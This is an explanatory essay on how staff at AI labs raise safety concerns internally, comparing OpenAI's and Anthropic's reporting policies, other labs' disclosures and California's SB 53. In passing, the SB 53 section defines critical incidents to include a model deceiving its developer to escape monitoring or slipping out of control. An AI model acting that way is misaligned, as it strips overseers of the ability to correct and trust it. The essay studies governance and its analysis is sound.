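# Psychological safety and the internal escalation of concerns in AI labs

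## What raising a concern inside an AI lab involves

A frontier AI developer, or AI lab, is a company that builds AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades the industry on safety, also covers Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Much of the testing used to decide whether a model is fit for release takes place inside these companies. The people who run the tests work for the company whose product they are judging. When one of them thinks a result is wrong, a good deal depends on whether that person can tell someone with the power to act without ending their career there.

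Many developers have also published rules for testing and safeguarding dangerous models. Anthropic released the first of these safety frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The research institute GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, counts 11 other companies with similar frameworks.

People in a lab may raise several kinds of concerns. A researcher may think an evaluation, which is a structured test of what a model can do, is flawed. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. An engineer may think a launch is premature even though every test came out well. Someone may notice that the company has broken its own safety framework and file a noncompliance report. Or the concern may be about a person, such as an executive who misled the board.

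OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) divides concerns into misconduct and AI safety concerns. The category can depend on intent. The policy lists noncompliance with OpenAI's safety framework as a safety concern, and an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. Someone who finds that a test never took place will seldom know whether a colleague forgot it or skipped it on purpose.

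### Speaking, silence and punishment

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error or disagreeing, without being punished or humiliated. The management scholar Amy Edmondson's research on work teams popularized the term. Because psychological safety is a belief, a company cannot create it just by publishing a policy. The belief can also be mistaken, as when a team feels safe until its manager first hears something unwelcome. It can vary within a company too, so evaluators may argue freely among themselves but go quiet when a vice-president joins the call.

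Voice means raising a problem or an idea at work with someone who could act on it, so complaining to a friend who has no say does not count. Silence means knowingly withholding a problem or an idea, which excludes people who never noticed the problem. Internal escalation means taking a concern to a higher or separate authority inside the company when ordinary discussion has not settled it. External whistleblowing means disclosing the concern to someone outside the company, such as a regulator, a legislator or the press.

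Retaliation is any adverse treatment of someone for raising a concern, from dismissal to exclusion from meetings. Staff may expect the milder forms. An insider quoted in *Call on AI companies* (2025) told the AI Whistleblower Initiative that using official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Retaliation can also have a chilling effect, in which colleagues who see a company punish someone for speaking up, or think they see it, keep quiet themselves.

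### Concerns that allege no crime

Ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report lawbreaking, but many AI safety concerns are not about lawbreaking. Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies made this complaint in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that existing protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

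In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, the lawyers Bullock and Arnold (2025) described a hypothetical case in which a routine internal test reveals that a new model, with a little prompting to get around its safeguards, can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from rivals, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, releases the model and publicly misrepresents the test results. Bullock and Arnold judged the illegality of this conduct "at the very least highly uncertain", and doubted that an employee fired for telling a government agency would have any legal recourse. When they wrote, California's general whistleblower statute was the most important protection for staff at these companies, but it covered only reports of law violations.

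California has since enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which narrows the gap in legal protection for employees who raise concerns about catastrophic dangers. A sloppy test or a rushed launch usually falls well short of catastrophe, so an employee who objects to one relies mainly on the company's own promises and the temperament of the people they work with.

### The routes, from a colleague to the board

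An employee may have up to six ways to raise a concern, though not every company offers them all. They differ in who learns the employee's identity. An anonymous report hides it from everyone, while a confidential report reveals it to a few people who must not pass it on.

| Route | Who hears the concern | Who learns the speaker's name | Who can stop a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague or manager | One person, and whoever that person tells | The same people | Usually nobody; a manager can withhold the team's approval or pass the concern up |
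| Launch review | The group that weighs the test results before release | Everyone in the review | The executive whom the group advises |
| Open forum, such as an internal message channel or a staff meeting | Anyone who reads or attends, often including executives | Everyone, unless the forum takes anonymous questions | Nobody directly; the forum works by pressure |
| Ombudsperson, an independent adviser outside the management line | The ombudsperson | The ombudsperson alone, unless the speaker agrees otherwise | Nobody |
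| Compliance team or reporting line | Compliance staff and the experts they consult | Nobody, or a few people in confidence | Nobody directly; compliance staff can refer the concern upwards |
| Board committee | Directors and the staff who brief them | The same people, unless the report is anonymous | The committee or the full board, if its powers extend to launches |

Under OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on dangerous capabilities and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides whether to launch. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which in OpenAI's wording has no ability to "filibuster". An employee who persuades every member of the group therefore still can't be sure that leadership will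 follow its advice. The board may reverse a decision afterwards, and OpenAI (2025) also gave the board's Safety and Security Committee the authority to delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns.

### An invented case: the outdated test

Suppose a lab plans to release a model on Thursday. On Tuesday morning, a researcher reading the results notices that the evaluation team measured the model's ability to help with biological weapons on a version saved five weeks earlier. Since then, the model has gone through more post-training, in which developers further train a model that has already learned from a large body of data so that it behaves and performs as they want. The launch documents present the old result as if it described the new model. The team had run short of time, and someone copied the number across without meaning to deceive anyone.

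The researcher knows that the safety evidence comes from an older version of the model, but not whether the current version is dangerous. How much this matters is debatable. If the older version scored far below the danger threshold and the later training was light, the result probably still holds. If the score was close to the threshold, five weeks of post-training might have pushed the model over it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives further post-training as an example of a change that could undermine an earlier judgement that a model's risks are acceptable.

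Practice varies enough that a colleague could defend the shortcut. In its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI reported running every evaluation on a "near-final release checkpoint" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model in training). Its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that xAI gave outside testers an early snapshot of that later model but took its reported results from the final version unless it stated otherwise. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that the final biological and chemical risk tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 used the released version, but has no such entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Llama 4. When the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days, compared with six months for GPT-4, the company defended its testing of "near final" models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests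 in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

A reasonable person could dismiss the researcher's concern. It doesn't allege an obvious crime, and whether it amounts to a breach of the lab's safety framework depends on the wording. Acting on it would mean rerunning the test and probably missing the Thursday deadline.

Asking the colleague who ran the test is easy and might settle the matter in ten minutes, since the team may have already rerun it. The manager is the natural person to ask next. A good manager will insist on a fresh run before the team signs off, but the manager may also be responsible for the launch date. If the manager says to let it go, the researcher effectively can no longer report the concern anonymously, because the manager will know who was worried about the old checkpoint.

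Raising the gap at the launch review would bring it to the people responsible for weighing it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group could recommend rerunning the test. OpenAI also has a fast track for reports of urgent risk, though whether a stale test qualifies would be a matter of judgement. The company has committed to documenting the group's decision and reasoning. But the researcher would have to criticise colleagues' work by name, in front of senior people, two days before a date that everyone in the room has been working towards.

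A post in an internal channel might reach hundreds of people within the hour, and one of them may know the answer. Executives who read it cannot later claim they didn't know. But nobody has to reply, the evaluation team will feel embarrassed, and if they had already rerun the test, the researcher will have been wrong in front of the whole company. The researcher could instead talk to an ombudsperson about how strong the concern is, whom to approach and how to word it, without being named to anyone else. That helps a lot if the researcher is afraid of the manager, but it does not get the test rerun, and there is little time left before Thursday.

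The reporting line accepts anonymous reports, but anonymity gives little protection here, since perhaps five people know which checkpoint the team tested. The line is also slow, because compliance staff must find experts to explain the problem to them. OpenAI concedes in its policy that evaluating such concerns "can be a high context endeavor". The company aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days, which in this case is launch day.

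The board committee is the strongest route because it could hold back the release, but it is also the least likely one for a matter of this size. Directors know a model mostly through what staff tell them, and they would want to know why the researcher had bypassed everyone below them. At OpenAI, compliance staff and subject experts decide which of the concerns they receive go to the committee.

The researcher could also take the concern outside the lab, but that would affect colleagues too. Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, made this objection to the 2024 open letter. In a post quoted by TIME, he wrote that safety work there needs a foundation of trust in which everyone knows that their colleagues "will keep their confidences". Or the researcher could say nothing, which would have no immediate consequences, and assume that the old result is probably fine and that someone more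 senior has surely checked it.

### What outsiders can see

Suppose the manager agrees, the team reruns the test over the weekend and the model comes out the following Tuesday. Outsiders will not learn that anyone objected, and they would know just as little if the researcher had kept quiet. They therefore cannot tell from a lack of news alone whether a lab has no problems, fixes the ones it has or has staff who are afraid to mention them.

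Public cases come disproportionately from escalations that went badly, which can make them misleading. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading labs of gambling with people's lives, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (Fortune, 2026). In a hypothetical example, staff at each of two labs raise 100 concerns a year. Managers at the first lab deal properly with 95 and dismiss five, while managers at the second deal properly with 20 and dismiss 80. If two people at each lab go to the press after their concerns are dismissed, the public sees two stories about each lab and cannot tell which one handles concerns better. It is plausible that so small a share would speak out at the second lab, since staff there may well be more afraid.

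The same bias affects statistics on whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Initiative cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's award programme showing that three-quarters of recipients first tried to resolve the matter internally. In the Initiative's own collection of AI and technology cases, external reports also usually followed a failed internal attempt. This is decent evidence that people try internal channels first, but it doesn't show how often internal reports succeed, because people whose companies fixed the problem don't collect awards.

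Even publicly known failures are hard to interpret. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired said the company had punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI replied that they had mishandled sensitive information but gave no further details, according to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

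Labs occasionally disclose problems they handled internally. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal in every instance. Such disclosures are useful, but the company chooses which lapses to publish. Anthropic said its own review found these lapses, but didn't mention whether an employee had complained first. Outside graders also depend on what companies choose to disclose. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 grades worked largely from public documents and a survey that only five of the nine companies completed.

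What happens inside has to be pieced together from several kinds of evidence, each suited to its own question:

- Company policies: what has a lab promised, and who would receive a report?
- Legal texts: which reports must a company accept, and whom may it not punish?
- Theory: what does a person weigh up before speaking?
- Experiments: does a particular pressure, such as a unanimous group, make people hold back?
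- Surveys: how many employees say that they feel safe, or that they have kept quiet?
- Hotline records: how often do people use a reporting line, and how often does an inquiry bear them out?
- Evaluations of ombudspersons and of speak-up guardians, staff whose job is to help colleagues raise concerns: does having such a person change what people report, and what happens next?
- The history of internal forums: what becomes of open debate once leaders start to restrict it?
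- Individual cases: how did leaders treat a particular dissenter, and what did speaking cost?

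## What the labs' own reporting policies promise

By January 2026, two of the big AI developers had published their policies for staff to report concerns. OpenAI's covers nearly anything an employee might object to, from fraud to a weak safeguard, while Anthropic's covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). For the other labs, outsiders can rely only on general codes of conduct and whatever the company chose to tell an organization that grades labs.

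### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI opened its Integrity Line for reporting concerns in April 2024 and first published its reporting policy that October. The current text, dated 12 January 2026, protects employees, interns, agents and contractors. It protects former employees, job applicants and suppliers only through an appendix for the European Union, where the law requires it.

OpenAI handles misconduct and AI safety concerns in different ways, and for a safety researcher this matters more than anything else in the document.

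Someone reporting misconduct at OpenAI can go to a manager, HR, Legal, Compliance or the security investigators, or use the Integrity Line. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and gives any credible allegation to an investigation team, which collects documents and interviews people to establish whether anyone broke a law or a company policy. The investigator discusses the findings with HR, then agrees on the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager". Barring extenuating circumstances, the person who made the report gets an update within 30 days. For certain complaints, such as retaliation or harassment, OpenAI may also ask the person 30 to 45 days after the case closes whether they have suffered for speaking up.

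The safety track is looser. OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns during ordinary work, in research discussions and launch meetings. Anyone who feels uncomfortable doing that, or who thinks the issue needs more attention, can escalate it to Compliance at any time, openly or through the Integrity Line. Compliance staff then consult experts on the subject. They try to establish whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information, not whether the concern is correct. If both conditions are met, the matter can end there, as a business or policy decision that belongs to somebody else. If not, Compliance can take it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

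OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation in nature" and sets no deadline for any part of the process. Compliance will tell the employee when the review has ended, but OpenAI warns that not every concern will be resolved to the employee's "complete satisfaction".

There is a decent argument for this approach. A formal investigation is meant to find someone who broke a rule. When qualified people disagree about whether a safeguard is strong enough, there may be no culprit, and a compliance officer is badly placed to judge who is right. A compliance officer can, however, check whether the decision makers saw the relevant evidence. But the arrangement offers very little to an employee who complains that well-informed executives are making a reckless decision, because a review with the goal OpenAI describes could find everything in order.

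The 2026 version is still a clear improvement on OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024). The earlier policy listed AI safety as one kind of misconduct and covered it only where someone had violated a law, a regulation or a company policy. It treated objections to launches or research plans as "business or policy decisions" and referred them to the teams in charge, so a researcher worried about a launch would have been sent back to the people running it. The 2026 version gives such objections a way around those people. It also gives Compliance the central role in a process that had relied heavily on the legal team, and it sets deadlines for misconduct cases, where the 2024 policy promised only a "timely" investigation. Anonymous reporters can now expect to hear back too, whereas the 2024 policy said that people who gave their names might receive feedback, case by case.

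The main text of OpenAI's new policy also omits the 2024 policy's ban on staff trying to find out who made an anonymous report. It contains only an assurance that OpenAI cannot access the metadata that would identify the person, but a manager could still recognise the author from the details of the complaint. OpenAI also dropped its request that staff not carry out their own review or investigation. This should help a researcher who wants to check the facts before involving anyone else, as long as the checking doesn't involve files the researcher has no permission to open.

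### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic published its RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy in December 2025. The policy covers only suspected breaches of the RSP, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit based in Germany. Anthropic handles lawbreaking and other misconduct under separate policies, which it had not made public. It wrote the RSP reporting policy for employees and board members, although AIWI read it as also open to research partners and outside evaluators.

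Anthropic staff can file anonymous reports on a platform run by Navex, an outside vendor. The reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. Reports about the officer's conduct go to Anthropic's President.

This means the officer both receives a complaint and judges it. Under the version of the RSP then in force, the officer also approved decisions to train and deploy models, interpreted the RSP, and regularly updated the board on substantial cases of noncompliance and overall trends. So the directors hear about broken commitments from the executive whose job was to make sure the company kept them.

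Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026, and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Because the reporting policy covers breaches of the RSP, each rewrite changes what staff can report. In its July *AI Safety Index* (2026), the non-profit Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse the February "walk-back" of its commitments to pause development. An Anthropic employee who agreed could not sensibly file a noncompliance report about the change, because changing the RSP does not breach it.

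Besides the anonymous channel for RSP violations, Anthropic gives staff an emergency alerting system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for safety suggestions and concerns, according to its Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026. Only the anonymous channel has a published policy.

### The outdated test under both procedures

In the invented case, the researcher learns two days before release that the bioweapons result came from a version of the model saved five weeks earlier.

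At OpenAI, the handling of the report depends on how Compliance classifies it. The stale result is a safety concern unless a colleague knowingly broke company policy, and an investigation would be the obvious way to find out whether someone did. But if Compliance classifies the report as a safety concern, there is no investigation and no deadline for a reply. A conscientious compliance officer would probably call the evaluation team that afternoon, but the policy doesn't require it.

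In substance, the case suits the safety track well. Compliance is supposed to check that decision makers have sufficient information, and here they don't, because they believe they are reading a result for the new model. But Compliance would consult experts, and few people at any lab understand biological risk evaluations. Some of them will be on the team that ran this one. If they say that five weeks of post-training makes no difference, a compliance officer has little basis for disagreeing. The researcher would learn that the review was over, quite possibly after the launch, and OpenAI describes no way to appeal.

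At Anthropic, the report could stall earlier, over whether a stale test violates the RSP at all. The rewritten RSP covers at length the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months, but a wrong number in the launch documents might never appear in one. In its 2026 survey answers to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic stated that the final safety tests on its latest flagship model used the version it released. A stale result at the next launch would depart from that practice, but the survey answers aren't part of the RSP.

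The subject of the test also matters, which few employees would guess. According to Anthropic, the thresholds in the RSP concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and the automation of research. Its assessments of cyberattack risk fall under a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet California's AI law and other regulations. A report about a stale bioweapons test might therefore qualify for the anonymous RSP channel, while one about an equally stale hacking test, on a literal reading, would not. Anthropic presumably wouldn't reject the second report on those grounds, but the researcher has to decide whether to rely on that before submitting it.

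If the report does qualify, it goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who knows what the test is for and so could order a new run the same day. This is an advantage over OpenAI's arrangement. But the officer may have approved the release based on the old result. In that case, the researcher would be asking a busy executive to conclude, two days before a launch, that they had made a mistake.

### Good faith, performance management and leaks

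Most of what OpenAI promises depends on a handful of definitions.

The policy protects people who report in good faith, meaning that they reasonably believe either that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs further attention. It doesn't protect anyone who knowingly makes a false or misleading report. The researcher can therefore be wrong about the saved version and still be protected. The weakness is the word "reasonably", because a sincere person can still seem unreasonable to the colleagues who know the subject best. This often happens to people who worry early about a risk that nobody has demonstrated. OpenAI's 2024 text protected a good-faith report "even if the concern later turns out to be unsubstantiated". The new definition omits that phrase, and although it probably covers the same honest mistakes, it leaves more room for dispute.

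It is also unclear how many times someone can raise the same concern and still be considered to be acting in good faith. Suppose Compliance looks into the stale test and decides that the right people have considered it, but the researcher raises it again the next week and the week after. OpenAI asks staff who dislike a decision to reflect on whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If they did, OpenAI says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". One manager might consider the third complaint conscientious, while another might describe it in a performance review as an inability to accept decisions.

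OpenAI's definition of retaliation is broad in most respects. It covers demotion, harassment and reduced responsibilities, as well as subtler treatment such as a pattern of deliberately isolating someone, but it excludes "honest feedback or performance management". OpenAI needs some exclusion of this kind, because otherwise an employee about to be dismissed for poor work could prevent the dismissal by filing a report. But a poor rating is also the most convenient way to punish someone, because ratings are partly subjective, the manager writes them, and the manager can always give reasons. Whether a rating is retaliation depends on the motive behind it, and the policy does not specify who decides that or what evidence they need.

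A company could address this by having someone outside the management line check any bad review or dismissal in the year after a report. The Future of Life Institute looks for something similar, at least 12 months of active monitoring for retaliation after an investigation ends. None of the eight companies it scored in November 2025 earned any points on that criterion. OpenAI's follow-up at 30 to 45 days is a start, but it may well come before the next performance review, and OpenAI's examples of cases that would receive one do not include safety concerns.

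The same document's list of misconduct includes unauthorised disclosure to third parties, taking documents outside OpenAI's IT systems unless the law protects doing so, and setting up or using communication channels that OpenAI has not approved. The 2024 list also included leaks but did not mention communication channels.

OpenAI has good reasons to keep its information confidential. Its secrets are valuable to competitors and foreign governments, and it cites national security in explaining why current and former staff may not reveal them. But employees who distrust their managers are the most likely to move a conversation to a private group chat, which could count as misconduct even if the conversation is responsible. A researcher who asked an outside biologist about the stale test would face the same risk. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, the two sides disagreed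 over the boundary between speaking up and mishandling information. Staff may, however, go to regulators or Congress without telling OpenAI first, and the company promises not to retaliate if they do so in good faith.

OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest before assigning a misconduct case, but it describes no separate way to report the Compliance team or the chief executive. In answers that the Future of Life Institute published in November 2025, OpenAI said that staff could report to a board member or board committee, and that its investigators could look into senior management on their own initiative. The policy it issued two months later does not include directors in its list of people who can receive reports, although it gives the list only as examples. The staff handling a serious misconduct case can choose whether to notify the board's Audit Committee.

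Anthropic's rule that the President takes over when a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer solves one version of this problem. It does much less for an employee who thinks the whole leadership knowingly approved a release that violated the company's commitments. The President, Daniela Amodei, co-founded the company and is the chief executive's sister. She might judge such a complaint fairly, but an employee can't know that before filing it.

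### What the other labs disclose

The other developers have published much less. The table draws on the OpenAI and Anthropic policies, the 2025 survey answers, and Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), a review of public documents. For Google DeepMind and xAI, most of the information comes from the companies' own descriptions of documents that outsiders cannot read.

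| Developer | What the public can read | What staff can report | Anonymous reports | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The full policy | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Yes | Misconduct: acknowledgement in two business days, update within 30 days. Safety concerns: none |
| Anthropic | The policy on RSP breaches | Publicly, RSP breaches; in the survey, also lawbreaking, other credible safety concerns, pressure to drop safety standards and misleading statements to outsiders | Yes | None given in the survey |
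| Google DeepMind | Google's general Code of Conduct | The same range as Anthropic's survey answer | Yes | Acknowledgement in seven days, updates within 30, outcome within 90 |
| Meta | A Code of Conduct that mentions an unpublished whistleblower policy | Matters under the Code; nothing specific to AI safety | Yes | None found |
| xAI | A short statement that staff may warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety | Violations of law and regulations | Yes, but with no technical protection specified | None |
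| Alibaba Cloud | A Code of Ethics | Violations of law, the Code and related policies | None found | None found |
| DeepSeek and Z.ai | Nothing found | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Microsoft, which the Institute does not grade, allows anonymous reports and forbids retaliation in its general Standards of Business Conduct. Mistral has disclosed that it has an internal policy but has not published the text.

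By Google DeepMind's own account, the concern of the researcher with the stale test would qualify there, and the researcher could take it to the leadership or to a regulator if the company missed its deadlines. At xAI, the same researcher would seem to have nothing to report unless using an old test result broke the law.

The Future of Life Institute also tried to score the quality of the policies. Its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (November 2025) rated eight companies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, such as whether former employees are protected and whether the person who made a report can appeal. Google DeepMind scored 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0, and the three Chinese companies got 0.5 or nothing. For comparison, the July edition gave ISO 37002, the international standard for whistleblowing systems, a score of 8.35.

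The averages combine fairly generous provisions on what an employee may report with much weaker ones on what happens next. The three leaders scored between 7 and 9 for provisions specific to AI safety, such as protecting someone who reports a breach of the company's safety framework. They scored between 1 and 3 on investigations and zero on checking whether the system works. No company earned a point for an appeals process, training staff or measuring results. Both published policies are newer than these scores, and OpenAI's deadlines would presumably earn it some points now.

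These scores are a poor guide to how safe it is to speak up.

Google DeepMind had scored only 1.54 in July 2025, the lowest of the companies that scored anything. In November the Institute still found no public policy from the company, but by then it had detailed survey answers about the company's internal policies, and those answers probably explain much of the rise in its score. AIWI cites an evaluation that put Google among the bottom three of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands for their whistleblowing systems.

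By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute considered the quality scores of Meta's reporting policy reasonable, but found that Meta undermined them by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and by "other suppression of dissent".

### The campaign to publish the policies

AIWI launched its "Publish Your Policies" campaign in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, lawyers and academics. Its open call, *AI Companies*, sorts companies by how much they disclose. At Level 0, a company only acknowledges that it has a policy. At Level 1, it publishes the text, including who investigates and what protection staff get. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and how many people left the company after making one. The levels measure only disclosure, so a company could reach Level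 2 even if the figures it published were poor.

In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, said that one AI company, which he declined to name, had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not respond when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies. Anthropic had told the Future of Life Institute that it expected to share more soon, and it did so a few weeks later.

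AIWI's praise for Anthropic for publishing its policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal is a little generous, given the timing. California's new AI law, which requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, took effect on 1 January 2026, two weeks after Anthropic published its policy and eleven days before OpenAI published its revision. Both companies deserve some credit for posting their policies online, which the law did not require, but they had to prepare their internal procedures around then anyway. The Information also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets.

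AIWI has examined OpenAI's policy more closely than anyone else outside the company. It judged the 2024 text against Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems and the EU's whistleblowing directive, with help from outside specialists including Wim Vandekerckhove, who convened the work on ISO 37002. It objected mainly that the legal team, whose first duty is to protect the company, ran much of the process. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version dealt at least partly with eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. It called the new policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company.

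That verdict seems fair as a comparison, since there was little competition. AIWI counted the new deadlines among the three main improvements but did not mention that OpenAI applies them only to misconduct reports, a large omission for the safety researchers AIWI exists to help.

AIWI's assessment of the remaining gaps is persuasive. OpenAI gives no details showing how independent Compliance is from executives. Only the EU appendix requires consent before sharing a reporter's identity. AIWI also found that the policy omits several commitments connected with the California law, such as monthly updates to the person who made the report. According to AIWI, OpenAI replied that it had begun revising the policy before the findings arrived, so it is hard to say how much the outside criticism achieved. AIWI accepts that OpenAI may do some of the missing things without writing them down.

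A more basic weakness is that employees may be unable to enforce these promises. American technology companies typically employ people at will, so they can dismiss them without giving a reason. AIWI warns that an internal policy creates no enforceable right unless the company makes it binding, and OpenAI has not clearly done so. An employee whom OpenAI punished for an honest report would have to find a statute that covered the case. Anthropic describes internal reports of RSP breaches as legally protected, but AIWI could not tell which law Anthropic meant.

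For these reasons AIWI advises employees to see a lawyer before escalating anything serious. It also cites research by Kohn and others showing that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This figure doesn't show how likely an internal reporter is to face retaliation. Most whistleblowers try internal channels first, and a company can hardly punish someone for a confidential tip to a regulator that it has never heard about, so internal reporters would make up most retaliation cases even if only a small fraction of them suffered retaliation.

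The companies' own records would be better evidence, but according to AIWI none of them publishes any. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% published statistics about their whistleblowing cases, which suggests that publication isn't too much to ask. Anthropic has gone furthest among the AI labs. It has committed to monitoring compliance with its reporting policy through internal and external reviews, and according to AIWI it informally shared some information about use of the channel during a review of the RSP with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

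Even a published count of reports would need interpreting, because a low count would not necessarily mean that employees had few concerns. Some may not know that the reporting line exists. A large share of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed did not know about or did not understand their company's system, though people willing to talk to a whistleblower charity may not be typical. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey said they were poorly informed about the procedures and that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". At least one former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned when someone took the company's training on internal whistleblowing.

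## What the law requires of internal channels, and where external whistleblowing begins

California requires the largest AI developers to run an anonymous internal channel, and the European Union requires private employers with at least 50 workers to run a confidential one. Both also let employees go straight to a public authority instead. Legal protection depends on who the employee is, whom they tell and what they have reason to believe, and many sensible safety concerns fall outside the rules.

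### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is usually called SB 53, after its bill number. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer, but only large ones must run an anonymous internal process.

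According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis of the Act by the legal research institute LawAI, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers as of late January 2026, and OpenAI was the only large one. That count is almost certainly out of date. An employee who doesn't know how much computing power went into a model can't be sure that the Act applies.

The Act itself protects "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that results in injury, or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. Someone who runs bioweapons evaluations almost certainly qualifies, but an engineer who happens to read the launch documents may not. LawAI thinks the phrase could cover anyone working on information security or only a few specialists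 in catastrophic risk, and that a court may have to decide.

Covered employees can report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public that results from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

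Few concerns will meet that definition. Covered employees can also report breaches of the Act's transparency rules, which will probably matter more in practice. These rules require large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who files a noncompliance report can therefore now allege a violation of law, rather than only a broken promise. California's older whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports lawbreaking, whether or not SB 53 covers them. In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case, where the company publicly misrepresented its test results, staff could now report a legal violation.

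Good faith is enough for an employee to use the anonymous process, but the ban on retaliation applies only if they had "reasonable cause to believe" that the information showed a danger or a violation. As LawAI points out, someone with a sincere but poorly founded concern could use the channel correctly, be identified by the company, and then have no claim under the Act. The Act doesn't forbid companies from trying to identify the person.

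Large developers must give the person who reported a concern monthly updates on the investigation and the company's actions. At least once a quarter, they must also share the reports and responses with their officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. OpenAI does not promise such updates in its safety track. Under the Act, Anthropic's directors would see the reports themselves, not just the Responsible Scaling Officer's account of them. But the Act sets no deadline for investigations, so a company could tell the person every month for a year that the concern is still under review.

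If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. They must show that the report was probably a contributing factor in how the company treated them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This helps when a manager uses a poor performance rating as a pretext, because a plausible reason is not enough. A court can also order a temporary halt to the retaliation, taking into account the chilling effect on colleagues, and can award legal fees.

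LawAI puts California's maximum fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, a negligible sum for a large developer. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the Act does not specify back pay or damages and leaves arbitration agreements in force, which may let a company keep a dispute out of open court. LawAI, however, reads existing Labor Code remedies, including damages, as available.

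### The late amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees. Legislators removed protection for the first three groups in early September 2025, a few weeks before the governor signed the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal of contractors among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. According to the analysis, outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, lost protection as a result.

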